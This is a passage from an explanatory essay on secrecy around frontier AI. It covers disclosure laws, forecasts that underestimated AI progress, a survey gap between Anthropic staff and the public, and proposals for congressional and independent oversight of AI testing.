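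Neither law reveals much about military AI. A state cannot order the Pentagon to publish anything, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. A company that trained a new model only for the Pentagon would seem to owe Californians a report, since the Pentagon is a third party, but the company could black out parts on national security grounds. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. The public would not learn through any of these laws about a model that an American intelligence agency had trained for itself.

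### Forecasts that were too slow

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that most events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

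| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
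| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, but both of his forecasts in the table were still much too low. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 64%.

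Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, including his own. Test scores and revenue are only part of what people mean by progress.

Secrecy cannot explain most of these errors. Companies published their test scores, and forecasters could try the released models. Seeing models two or even seven months early would have shifted a forecast by months, but Todd's forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was off by more than three years, and the researchers' date for mathematics was off by about 28 years.

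Cotra made a similar mistake in 2020, before she joined METR, when she used publicly known trends in computing power to estimate that AGI would probably arrive in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions were right, but her date was about twenty years too late.

Secrecy may explain a little more than this suggests. Employees who knew how well new training methods were working had more reason to expect the faster trend to last. Company leaders had that knowledge and forecast relatively well. But they also benefit from high expectations, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress will seem to forecast well when progress is rapid.

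### What insiders and the public expect

Anthropic published two surveys in October 2026 that help separate inside knowledge from optimism. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults from 11 to 23 August, with results weighted to represent the country. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff from 9 to 12 August. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* report the main results.

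| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Can today's AI plan, run and publish a study like a qualified scientist? | About 25% yes | About 25% yes |
| Will AI carry out research by itself by 2027? | About 90% yes | 38% yes |
| Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes | 39% yes |
| How much of your own work could AI do by 2030? | 75% on average | 28% on average (workers only) |

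The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained the disagreement, the staff should also have rated today's AI more highly. That is a good argument against the idea that Anthropic's employees know of some astonishing ability that the public hasn't heard of, because they often get to try unreleased models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

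But employees can also see how quickly each internal model replaces the last, which METR found public models concealed. Some of their optimism may therefore come from evidence, but some probably comes from other sources, because people who expect great things from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and staff who own shares gain if others agree with them. Using AI also seems to raise expectations. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it.

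The public's expectations may be catching up. In a second survey of 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. Months earlier, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### How much to tell, and whom

Secrecy prevents voters from checking much of what leaders tell them about the race, such as Trump's claim that the United States is ahead "by a lot". Refusals to release documents can also feed rumours of a hidden AGI. Oversight suffers too, and TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that Congress has also lacked information about the testing framework.

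A secret test also does little to reassure people. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that testing is meant to provide a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which is of little use if nobody knows who the testers are or what they look for. Outsiders may suspect that officials passed a model as a favour or blocked one out of spite. Trust is already low. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that only 15% of nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed in late 2025 trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology.

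Officials and companies also have real reasons for secrecy. Details of a security test could help attackers, and a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. A list of firms with early access to a powerful model would help thieves choose targets. McCandlish's worry about a road map is also reasonable, since a method that doubles one company's pace could do the same for its rivals. News about the pace can be risky too, because developers who learn that a rival is close behind may cut corners.

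These reasons apply mainly to methods, test questions and names. They are much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the broad standards a model must meet or the number of models that have failed. If the seven-page framework mixes harmless rules with sensitive details, officials could black out the details and publish the rest. Homeland Security News Wire, which accepts that some of the material should stay classified, recommends targeted restrictions of this kind.

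The America First Policy Institute wants companies to tell the government more. It suggests extending the voluntary tests to undisclosed models, requiring companies to hand over any model that beats their previous best, or having them report regularly on what their internal models can do. Regular reports would be the easiest to introduce and would give agencies fewer copies of dangerous models to protect. But all three proposals would inform only officials, so the gap between what the NSA and the public know about frontier AI would grow.

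Legislators could narrow the gap in public knowledge. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants its members to see METR's full report. The intelligence committees already receive classified briefings on secret programmes, so they could read the unpublished pages without releasing them. They would need technical staff to interpret the evidence, which even METR's specialists found hard. They could tell voters little about what they had read, but they could say whether a company's public statements were misleading.

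Independent evaluators can tell the public more, and Anthropic has promised to let some work inside the company. METR's experience suggests that evaluators need a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill, and that companies should have to justify each redaction to someone else. METR's October proposal for better informing the public lists the broad questions about AI-driven research that people need answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. A company could answer some of these questions, such as how fast its models are improving, with a number and a margin of error, without explaining how it trains the models.
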